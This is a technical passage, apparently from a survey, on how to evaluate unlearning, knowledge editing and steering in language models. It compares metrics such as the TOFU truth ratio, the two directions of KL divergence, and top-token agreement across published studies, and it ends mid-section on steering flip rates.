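TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, comes with a test against the retrained model. For each question $q$ in the forget set, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in the same form. If the correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction, a wrong one says that it is romance. The truth ratio compares them:

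$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents turn each probability into an average per token. A ratio near 0 means the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the incorrect ones, and a ratio of 1 means it gives them equal probability. The ratio uses a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

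The evaluator computes the ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and compares the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ be the shares of questions with a ratio of at most $x$ under the unlearned and retrained models. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \sup_x \left|F_U(x) - F_R(x)\right|$$

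With $n$ questions for each model, the formulas in the TOFU paper give a p-value of about

$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. A value above 0.05 means the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models, which counts as good forgetting.

A p-value is a poor measure of distance, however, because it depends on the number of questions. With 400 questions, a model fails once the gap $D$ exceeds 0.096, but with 40 it can pass with a gap of 0.30. Maini and colleagues' own checks show this effect. For each size of forget set, they compared a retrained model with a base model that had not been trained on any TOFU author. The gaps in the table are calculated from their p-values.

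| Forget set | Questions | Forget quality | Implied gap $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of authors | 400 | 0.0031 | 0.13 |
| 5% of authors | 200 | 0.0297 | 0.15 |
| 1% of authors | 40 | 0.165 | 0.25 |

The base model passes only where its gap is largest. It fails twice even though it has no information about the forgotten authors, presumably because the retrained models had learned from the remaining authors what a TOFU answer usually looks like. The test therefore measures resemblance to one particular model, so a model can't pass just by lacking that information.

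Passing the test doesn't require the right probabilities either. Hossain and Kagal ran it on models after editing methods had replaced the forgotten answers with the word "dummy" or with wrong answers. One of these methods, IKE, adds examples to the prompt.

| Model | Per-token probability of forgotten answers | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.148 | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.153 |
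| IKE, wrong answers | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| Gradient ascent | about $10^{-35}$ | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.000 |

Two of the edited models pass, although one gives the forgotten answers a twelfth of the reference probability and the other gives them more than twice as much. Both can pass because multiplying the probabilities of right and wrong answers by the same factor leaves the truth ratio unchanged. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish could therefore pass, and they pair forget quality with model utility, a combined score for performance on everything else. Using both measures does rule out the ROME model here.

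The choice of reference answer also matters. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of TOFU. Computed with paraphrased answers, the log forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which was still a clear failure but looked like substantial progress. Yet in their examples the model repeated the original answers word for word. When they computed the score with those original answers instead, it fell to −31.05.

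### Why zero is the wrong target

Gradient ascent drove the probability of the forgotten answers to practically nothing and got the worst forget quality in the table. That poor score is right, because a model that never saw a fact still guesses it sometimes, as Reisizadeh and colleagues found with the retrained TOFU model. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports that on MUSE's news articles, the retrained model scored 20.16 for verbatim recall and 31.70 for knowledge of the contents, compared with 57.89 and 64.43 for the original model. Gradient ascent scored zero on both measures and on usefulness on the retain set.

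As an example of ignorance, Cho and colleagues asked three retrained models, which differed only in their random seed, for the profession of an invented author's father. All three gave a good deal of probability to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" (about 15%, 41% and 18%). The probability of "a professional videographer" varied more, from 30% to 0.2%. But none of the five unlearned models gave any of the retrained models' ten most likely answers a probability much above one in a million. The unlearned models' most likely outputs were repeated words, gibberish or, from a model trained to decline, "My understanding doesn't cover that subject." One of the retrained models gave that refusal a probability of around $10^{-31}$.

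Many unlearning methods nevertheless aim for a refusal, for a uniform distribution over answers, or for a low cap on the old answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* points out that each is right only in a special case, when the retrained model would itself refuse, would have no preference, or would give the old answer almost no probability. The paper also calculates the minimum cost of a cap that is too low. Suppose the retrained model $p_R$ gives a set of answers a total probability of $\rho$, and the unlearned model $\pi$ gives them at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha < \rho$. Then

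$$\text{KL}(p_R \,\|\, \pi) \;\ge\; \rho\log\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}$$

The right-hand side is the divergence after sorting all answers into two groups, inside and outside the set. Merging outcomes this way can never increase a KL divergence. If $\rho$ is 0.15, the divergence is at least 0.61 nats for a cap of 0.001 and at least 1.65 nats for a cap of one in a million.

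Pushing the old answer's probability below the reference level is called over-forgetting. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term for unlearning so strong that it damages the whole model, and note that gibberish replies to forget-set prompts make it obvious that something was unlearned. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes the privacy risk that an attacker can infer that forgotten text was in the training data if the model treats it differently from text it never saw.

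MUSE's privacy score shows how far an edit can overshoot. A score of zero means the forgotten articles are no easier to identify than they would be with the retrained model. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports a score of −98.71 for the original model and 108.91 for the model unlearned with NPO. NPO moved the score past zero and left it slightly further away than before.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) calls this the Streisand effect and notes that, while an auditor looks for a large change in the probability of the deleted text as proof of deletion, anyone else who can measure that change learns what the developer deleted. How much this matters depends on what was deleted. The fact that a particular patient's record was in the training data may be very sensitive, but few people would be surprised to learn that a developer had removed material on nerve agents.

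### How much belief in an old fact should survive

A knowledge edit adds a claim instead of removing data, so the natural reference is what a rational reasoner would believe after learning the claim. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a small world in which they could calculate those beliefs exactly.

Researchers generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from 100,000 Wikidata facts and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them. To add noise, they stated each fact ten times, with the true object at least six times and other objects in the rest. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object, adds the observed counts, and treats an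 edit as further observations with a chosen weight.

A simplified example shows how much of the old belief survives. Suppose that a person could have attended only three schools, and that eight sentences name Yale, two name Harvard and none names Oxford. With the imaginary observations, the counts are 9, 3 and 1. An edit to Oxford with weight $w$ gives

$$P(\text{Oxford}) = \frac{1 + w}{13 + w}, \qquad P(\text{Yale}) = \frac{9}{13 + w}$$

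Hase and colleagues used the smallest weight that gave the new answer a probability of at least 95%. In this example that weight is 227, which leaves Yale with a probability of 3.75%. A weight of 1,000 would leave it with 0.9%. A rational reasoner therefore keeps some belief in the old fact, and how much depends on the strength of the evidence for the new one. Ordinary editing benchmarks don't specify that strength and treat every edit as certain.

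The researchers edited the language model with a fine-tuning method very similar to ROME. The table covers the edits that should have changed a second, dependent fact about the same subject. Agreement is the share of cases where the language model and the Bayesian model had the same top answer. Error is the average absolute difference between their probabilities.

| | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
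|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

In one case, an edit changed the university the model gave for Grace Stone Coates, but her most likely occupation remained Hollywood producer, whereas in the Bayesian model it changed to politician. The edited model also still didn't label the new sentence true when asked whether it was. An argmax test on the edited prompt would have counted the edit as a complete success.

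The edits may have wiped out the old answer more thoroughly than the evidence justified, despite the small error on the edited fact. If the Bayesian target was about 95%, a model that put 100% on the new answer would have an error of 0.05, close to what the researchers measured. The dependent facts already had an error of 0.34 before any edit, so the edit caused only part of the final 0.59.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and that their Bayesian reasoner was only one of many possible ones and was given the dependencies between facts in advance. They also raise the more basic objection that a language model may be more like a database, or an actor voicing many authors, than a believer. In that case, the developers are responsible for keeping the entries consistent. Even a model with beliefs could express doubt in two ways, by giving an answer a probability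 of 80% or by giving 100% to the sentence "I am 80% sure". An edit that sets the token probability to 95% may leave the stated confidence unchanged.

For real facts, nobody can compute the Bayesian answer. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, it isn't clear how much probability should go to each country. But a developer can say how certain the new fact is. If a company has changed its chief executive, there is no reason to keep 4% probability on the old one when the question is who holds the job now. If a date is disputed, it may well be right to split the probability between the possible dates.

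### A stated rate for steering

Steering doesn't remove training data or add a new fact, so the developer can't find the target by retraining without the data or reasoning from the fact. They have to choose a target rate as a matter of policy, such as flattery in at most 5% of replies to a given set of prompts. The rate needn't be zero, since a model that never refuses, for example, is no better than one that refuses too often.

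A rate alone leaves open what the other replies should look like. The simplest answer is to leave their relative probabilities alone. If the original model $P$ shows the behaviour at a rate of $p_0$ and the target is $r$, the reference distribution is

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} P(y)\, r/p_0 & \text{if } y \text{ shows the behaviour} \\ P(y)\,(1-r)/(1-p_0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a model flatters 40% of the time and the target is 5%, the edit should multiply the probability of every flattering reply by 0.125 and of every other reply by 1.58. Of all distributions that flatter 5% of the time, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, in either direction.

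### The direction of KL divergence

After choosing a reference, an evaluator must choose how to measure the edited model's distance from it. KL divergence has two directions, which treat leftover probability very differently. Let $Q$ be the reference and $P$ the edited model. The log score induces $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, which weights each answer by its probability in the reference. The reverse, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, weights each answer by its probability in the edited model.

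This example uses the Eiffel Tower edit again, with a hypothetical reference distribution that gives Rome a probability of 0.90, Paris 0.001 and all other answers together 0.099. Models A and B are the same as before, and Model D is new.

| Model | Rome | Paris | Other | $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ | $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.449 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
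| D | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Model A gives Paris 400 times its reference probability. In $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, the term for Paris is $0.001 \times \log(0.001/0.40)$, or −0.006, so the excess probability slightly lowers the total. The 0.50 comes entirely from Rome and the other answers, which get less probability than they do in the reference. In $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, the term for Paris is $0.40 \times \log 400$, or 2.40, which outweighs all the other terms.

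A developer who compares editors by log loss is using $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, which barely penalizes probability left on the old answer. It ranks Model D first, even though Model D would output "Paris" about one time in seven. $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ ranks Model B first.

For over-forgetting, the strengths of the two divergences are reversed. If the reference gives the old answer 15% and the unlearned model gives it $10^{-35}$, with all other answers in their correct proportions, $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 11.7 and $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 0.16. An evaluator who wants to detect both failures needs both divergences.

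Cho and colleagues' metric, FADE, adds the two together. They draw 100 answers per question from each model and compare the log probabilities that both models give those answers. On TOFU, models retrained with different seeds were closer to each other than any of the five unlearning methods they tested came to the retrained model. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. The sum can't show whether a model has kept too much or suppressed too much, so it is better to report the two parts separately.

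The choice of prompts matters as much as the direction of the KL divergence. Yang and Yeung measured $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is sensitive to leftovers, on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. In new phrasings, models that scored well on this measure still gave the forgotten facts a log-probability 2.82 nats higher than facts they had never learned, making the forgotten facts about 17 times as probable. What the distributions describe also matters. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports a KL divergence from the retrained model of only 0.016 for its own method, but this figure compares how truth ratios are distributed across questions, so, like forget quality, it can miss a change in the absolute probabilities.

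### When retraining costs too much

TOFU makes retraining practical by teaching the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, so the reference needs only a second short round. For knowledge learned in pretraining, a developer usually has to use a proxy. *Position* calls for using the strongest reasonable proxy and stating explicitly what it is.

One candidate is the model from before it learned either the forget set or the retain set. But learning the retain set also changes how a model answers questions about the forget set, as the TOFU base model showed. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) corrects for this by measuring how much training on the retain set shifts a model's scores on unrelated, unseen text. Under this method, scores on the forget set should shift by the same amount if unlearning has worked. The correction assumes that the retain set helps no more with the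 forgotten facts than with anything else.

Yang and Yeung's proxy is a set of facts that the model never learned, matched in type to the forgotten ones. They check whether unlearning has left the forgotten facts less surprising than the never-learned ones, after subtracting how surprising each fact was under the base model. In 45 test settings with invented facts, the check rejected the model that still had the knowledge every time and accepted the retrained model 44 times.

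On TOFU, the check rejected every unlearned model. The retrained TOFU model's loss on the forgotten answers is only about 0.5 to 2 nats, while the loss on comparable new questions, the check's proxy, is about 8. Successful unlearning therefore could not reach the proxy's level. The check assumes that a retrained model would have as high a loss on forgotten facts as on facts it was never taught, which is false whenever the answer can be inferred from the retained data. Yang and Yeung prove that the problem is general. If an evaluator without a retrained model cannot distinguish two situations in which retraining would give different results, no selection rule can be right in both.

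An evaluator can check in advance whether the proxy is usable. Yang and Yeung put the retained evidence for a fact into the base model's prompt, then compared its loss on the fact with that of the model that had learned it. A large difference means that the fact can't be inferred and the proxy is usable. In a controlled test with five levels of inferability, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between retrained and original models. It was off by 1.7 nats on average, so evaluators can use it to judge whether a proxy is suitable, but not to set the target probability.

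## What knowledge edits do to old facts and unrelated answers

On the exact prompt a developer edits, a strong editor can leave the old answer with almost no probability, as Hase and colleagues' scores for ROME implied. But the new answer may not last if the developer trains the model further. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) used ROME and other editors to change facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, and every edit succeeded at first. After they fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated data, the models generally kept the new answers less often than facts learned in pretraining. The retention score measures only whether the new answer is still the model's first choice, so a lost edit doesn't necessarily mean that the old answer came back.

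The old answer can return even without further training when a different prompt brings up the same fact. Edits also change the answers to unrelated questions.

### The old answer in other contexts

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied edits that work on the plain question but fail in certain contexts, where the model goes back to its old answer. They call this superficial editing. They tested seven editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B), using facts from CounterFact and zsRE and three kinds of context.

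AlphaEdit passed the pairwise test on 100% of the CounterFact edits to Llama, but the model returned to the old answer in 72.5%, 68.2% and 34.5% of cases in the three kinds of context. In the worst kind, the rate was 70.3% for PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, and 61.7% for ROME. The highest rate on CounterFact was 79.5%, for MEMIT on the larger Qwen model.

Xie and colleagues built their test sets only from facts that had already reverted after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older editor called MEND. These rates therefore describe facts known to be vulnerable, and don't mean that 70% of all edits are superficial. The selection didn't use AlphaEdit or PMET, so their high rates show that a fact that reverts under one editor often reverts under another.

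The researchers also measured the average probabilities of both answers in these contexts. The last two columns of the table show the probabilities after the researchers switched off a few of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between token positions.

| Model and editor | Old answer | New answer | Old answer, heads off | New answer, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
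| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2% | 16.5% | 35.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9% | 15.7% | 37.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% | 11.8% | 36.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% | 14.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% |

The old answer was at least three times as probable as the new one in every row, so these reversions did not depend on rounding or a small change in temperature.

Xie and colleagues converted the model's internal states at each layer into next-token distributions to find out where the old answer came from. At the last token of the subject's name, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers. The contexts weakened the new answer there, roughly between layers 5 and 15 in Llama, but did not strengthen the old one. The old answer entered later, at the last token of the prompt, through attention heads in layers 23 to 31.

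This makes sense because ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward blocks in earlier layers and leave the later attention heads unchanged. But the heads are only part of the explanation, because the old answer was still more probable than the new one after the researchers switched the heads off.

The researchers found a similar pattern in unlearning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with gradient ascent and collected 50 questions that it normally refused to answer but answered under adversarial prompts. Under those prompts, the first token of the old answer had an average probability of 54%. Removing the most important directions in a few attention heads lowered this average to 29%.

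### Questions that depend on the edited fact

If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model should also answer "France" when asked which country the Space Needle is in. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, because the model has to combine the edited fact with another one.

*Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) links failures on multi-hop questions to residual probability. The researchers edited GPT-J with ROME, scored how much of the old facts remained, and grouped the questions by that score. Where more of the old facts remained, the model gave the original answer more often and the correct new answer less often. This is a correlation, and some facts may be harder both to edit and to reason about. But it suggests that traces of an old fact too weak to change the answer to the direct question can still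 affect answers that build on it.

*Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge* (2024) compares the full distributions before and after editing using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions and can't exceed $\log 2$. On reasoning questions, every edited model stayed closer to the original than the in-context editor IKE did on direct questions. The edits changed the distribution relatively little where the model needed to use the new fact, so the model tended to give the outdated answer.

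### Negation and true-or-false questions

An edit can also fail by making the new answer too strong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests whether editing methods teach a model a fact or merely tie the new answer to the subject's name. The researchers tested nine recent methods on two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset.

In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which the model should not complete with "English". Depending on the editor, edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 67% to 77% of the negated prompts on CounterFact, 83% to 89% on zsRE, and 52% to 65% on MQuAKE. When the researchers edited in the negated sentence ("is not English") and asked the positive question, the models still gave the negated answer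 (here, "English") in 76% to 86% of the CounterFact cases.

The paper overstates this by calling it a complete collapse on all four datasets. On WikiCounterfact, only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts produced the new answer. The main results also include no unedited model, so some of the failures may reflect a general weakness with negation.

The researchers also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model produced the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but judged the statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. CounterFact's new answers are false, and a model that still held the old fact would call them false, so the low score is a sign that the old fact survived in the true-or-false format. Hase and colleagues saw the same gap in their much smaller model. One exception was an editor called EMMET, which produced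 the new answer on only 38.2% of the MQuAKE prompts, although the model judged 74.1% of the statements correctly.

### Choosing between the old and new answers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, compared both answers' probabilities with the model's behaviour on multiple-choice questions that listed both. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with zsRE facts. Their likelihood margin is the average of

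$$\log P_{\text{edited}}(y_{\text{new}} \mid x) - \log P_{\text{edited}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

where $y_{\text{old}}$ is the answer the model gave before the edit.

| Editor | Margin on edited questions | Margin on paraphrases | Generated the new answer | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 10.94 | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 6.65 | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 0.99 | 58.5% | 37.3% |
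| No edit | – | – | 18.1% | 33.7% |

A margin of 14.40 means the new answer is typically more than a million times as probable as the old one. UltraEdit's margin on paraphrases corresponds to a ratio of only 2.7, so the two answers are typically fairly close in probability when the prompt is reworded, as in Model A. All these margins are positive, so recording only their signs would hide this difference.

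Even when an edit makes the new answer far more probable than the old one, the model may not choose it in another question format. RLEdit made the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one on the edited question, but the model chose the new answer in the multiple-choice test only 41.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues conclude that the editor had not really changed the model's memory. It seems safer to conclude only that the edit did not carry over to the multiple-choice format, because that prompt displays the old answer and asks for a different kind of response.

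The researchers then edited the same 1,000 facts twice more, first to a false answer and then back to the correct one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first edit but only 56.8% of the time after the third, even though both edits had the same target.

### Accuracy and agreement on unrelated questions

An edit should leave other facts unchanged, a property known as specificity or locality. Evaluators can measure it by accuracy, which compares the edited model's answers with the correct ones in a dataset, or by agreement, which compares them with the same model's outputs before the edit.

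CounterFact uses the accuracy approach. After an edit that changes Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the evaluator asks about another French speaker, such as Montesquieu. Meng and colleagues count the answer as preserved if "French" is still more probable than "English". This test misses the same changes as the pairwise test for edit success. If the probability of "French" fell from 0.90 to 0.10 and "English" had 0.05, the model would pass, even if it now answered "German".

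*Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when a question has several correct answers, an edit that adds another can leave the ranking intact while sharply lowering the probabilities of the existing answers. The paper therefore reports the mean probability of the correct answers after the edit divided by their mean probability before it, and the same ratio for false answers.

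Accuracy tests also rely on the model having known the answer before the edit. Liu and colleagues found that only about a third of the zsRE specificity questions matched what Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew, so the rest test whether an edit preserved knowledge the model never had. On CounterFact, 51% of the questions matched. The unedited model passed the pairwise test on 97.6% of those, but also on 81.2% of the questions it got wrong.

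### The origin of the KL test

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a specificity test based on the model's whole next-token distribution. Its example is a ROME edit that changes the Louvre's location to Rome. If the prompt mentions the Louvre first, the edited model also completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also makes related words such as "Vatican" more likely. A test that compares only "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect that change.

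They made two changes to CounterFact's specificity test. They put the edited statement in front of each unrelated prompt, and they measured the KL divergence of the edited model $P^*$ from the original model $P$ over the full vocabulary $\mathcal{W}$:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

On GPT-J, adding a sentence that mentioned the edited fact lowered ROME's pairwise specificity from 0.79 to 0.33 and MEMIT's from 0.82 to 0.40. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the added sentence caused part of the drop. The divergence rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for a constrained form of fine-tuning.

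These ratios are more useful than the absolute values, which are too small to be the sum in the formula. The published divergence for ROME with the added sentence is 0.000018. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small could change the average gap between two tokens' probabilities by at most about 0.006. But on the same prompts, the average gap between the correct and the inserted answer changed by 0.23, from 0.11 to −0.12. The researchers may have averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, which would put the actual divergence near 0.9.

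The NKL, in its published direction, is better at detecting the loss of old answers than the arrival of new ones. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.0001 to 0.10 on an unrelated prompt and shrinks every other probability in proportion. The NKL is then only 0.10, while the reverse divergence is 0.60.

### How well each measure tracks the strength of an edit

Liu and colleagues also use the KL divergence from the original model to the edited one, calculated at the last token of the question. They add a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between the $k$ most probable tokens before and after the edit:

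$$\frac{|S_k(q, \theta) \cap S_k(q, \theta^*)|}{k}$$

Here $S_k(q, \theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens for question $q$ under the original weights $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ is the edited weights. With $k = 1$, the measure is the share of questions whose top token stays the same after the edit.

Liu and colleagues compared the measures on edits that disturb the model by different amounts. To produce these, they varied the weight of MEMIT's regulariser, a penalty for changing what the edited layers do with other facts, by a factor of 10,000. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each setting. All columns except the first two are percentages.

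| Weight of the penalty | KL divergence | Same top token | Top-10 overlap | Pairwise accuracy | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 21.3 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 22.2 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 89.2 | 23.8 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 87.7 | 23.4 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 87.2 | 23.1 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 87.1 | 23.0 |

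KL divergence and top-k overlap rank the six models in the same order as the size of the disturbance in the edited layers, with a Kendall rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation is 0.87 for pairwise accuracy and 0.20 for exact-match accuracy. Pairwise accuracy ranks the models fairly well, but it varies by less than three points, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the edits had done almost no damage.

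Top-token agreement also has a correlation of 1.00, even though it discards every probability. The improvement therefore comes mainly from comparing the edited model with the original model instead of with a dataset, which can help a top-token metric as much as a distributional one. KL divergence was not perfect in every setting. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on zsRE, it fell slightly, from 5.02 to 4.76, when the researchers reduced the penalty from 1,500 to 150, while top-token agreement continued to decline.

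The experiment is also limited by design because the penalty restricts how much an edit changes the model, so any good measure of change should correlate with the penalty's strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this strength doesn't fully determine specificity, and a perfect correlation doesn't show that the changes were harmful.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between editors. Liu and colleagues tested ten, and these are some of their results on zsRE:

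| Editor | Edit success | Teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated questions | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.1% | 38.6% | 100% | 0 |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 45.3% | 32.6% | 0.92 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 48.0% | 13.8% | 2.19 |

AdaEdit changed the top token on 86% of the unrelated questions, compared with 54% for MEMIT. Yet AdaEdit looks best when judged by accuracy, which even suggests that it improved the model's unrelated knowledge.

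The researchers also checked whether each measure ranked the ten editors similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. Top-token agreement was the most consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two datasets. The correlation was 0.75 for KL divergence, 0.28 for exact-match accuracy, and −0.09 for both the pairwise and teacher-forced scores. An editor's ranking on either of the last two scores is almost no help in predicting how it will do on another dataset.

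### Shifts that a single score misses

A simple check for side effects is whether the new answer appears where it doesn't belong. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, show how much this check can miss. They edited CounterFact facts with AlphaEdit and tested prompts about other subjects. Some prompts reused the wording of the edit prompt, while others asked for the same information in very different words.

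An edited answer appeared among the 20 most probable tokens for only 2.3% of the similarly worded prompts and 2.1% of the others, but the top token changed for 56.6% and 49.3% of them, respectively. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) over the leading tokens was 0.56 and 0.49, which means about half of the probability had moved to different tokens.

The shift was large even when unrelated questions were worded differently from the edit, and somewhat larger on every measure when the wording was similar. A test set with only differently worded questions would understate the side effects.

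Accuracy can also stay steady when probabilities shift a lot. In the multiple-choice study, Gu and colleagues measured how far the log probability of the model's pre-edit answer moved, in either direction, on unrelated questions. The average for AlphaEdit was 6.32, equivalent to a factor of more than 500 in probability. Yet a language model acting as judge rated 42.1% of the edited model's answers to unrelated questions as correct, compared with 44.4% for the unedited model.

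### Is the change just rewording?

Much of this movement may be harmless. If a model used to answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and now answers "MIT", its top token has changed even though it still knows the same fact. Suppose it gave the two forms probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 before an unrelated edit, and 0.10 and 0.90 afterwards. The KL divergence would be 1.76, far more than MEMIT's average of 0.59 on zsRE, even though both answers are correct.

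For complete answers, an evaluator can separate the two kinds of change exactly. Let $m$ be the meaning of an answer $y$. Then

$$\text{KL}(P_Y \,\|\, P^*_Y) = \text{KL}(P_M \,\|\, P^*_M) + \sum_m P(m)\, \text{KL}\big(P(y \mid m) \,\|\, P^*(y \mid m)\big)$$

The first term on the right measures changes in the meaning of the model's answers, and the second measures changes in their wording. In the MIT example, the first term is zero. To estimate these terms, the evaluator would have to sample answers from both models and group them by meaning, which requires a reliable judge.

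Liu and colleagues criticise exact-match accuracy for penalising differently worded answers such as "MIT", but their own measures are also sensitive to wording, because they use only the distribution of the first token after the question. Rewording probably explains part of their zsRE results. The share of answers to unrelated questions that exactly matched the dataset's wording rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.1% after MEMIT and 10.0% after AdaEdit. The 2,000 edits with short answers probably taught a chat model to answer briefly, which would change many first tokens without changing any facts.

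But rewording doesn't account for everything. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind the multiple-choice study) gives an example in which an edit about the basketball player Klay Thompson damaged an answer about his teammate Steph Curry. Before the edit, the model correctly said that Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, its answer still began with "The Golden State Warriors" but went on to say he had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The specificity score was still a perfect 1.0, because such scores usually depend on the first token.

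To check for this more widely, the researchers asked people to rate, from 0 to 5, the answers to 20 edited questions and related ones. Raters gave full marks to essentially correct answers even if they were clumsy, so rewording alone should not have lowered the scores. AlphaEdit scored 96.6% on edit success and 96.2% on specificity, but the average rating fell from 3.90 to 3.50 on the edited questions and from 3.60 to 2.90 on one set of related questions. Ratings also fell for MEMIT and ROME.

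The researchers then measured how much a model's answers varied between repeated samples and between paraphrases of the same question. After single edits, this uncertainty rose by 12% to 87% across every combination of editor, model and dataset they tested. It rose even with IKE, which does not change the weights, so the increase does not depend on changing them. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to harm, since ROME raised it more than MEMIT did (54% against 43%), but MEMIT's ratings fell further on average.

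More edits can do broader damage. In the multiple-choice study, AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, declined steadily as the number of edits grew towards 20,000. Rewording is unlikely to explain a steady decline across several tests. A large KL divergence on unrelated prompts is therefore a reason to read or grade the answers, but it doesn't show how many of them have become wrong.

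## Measuring behaviour changed by steering

A steered behaviour usually has no single old answer to check for, so researchers write test questions with two options, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They measure which option the model prefers, or by how much. Alternatively, they leave out the options and judge what the model writes.

### Flip rates, margins and judged text

The flip rate is the share of test cases in which steering changes the model's choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used it to study whether a model calls an external tool or responds without one. Their suppression flip rate is

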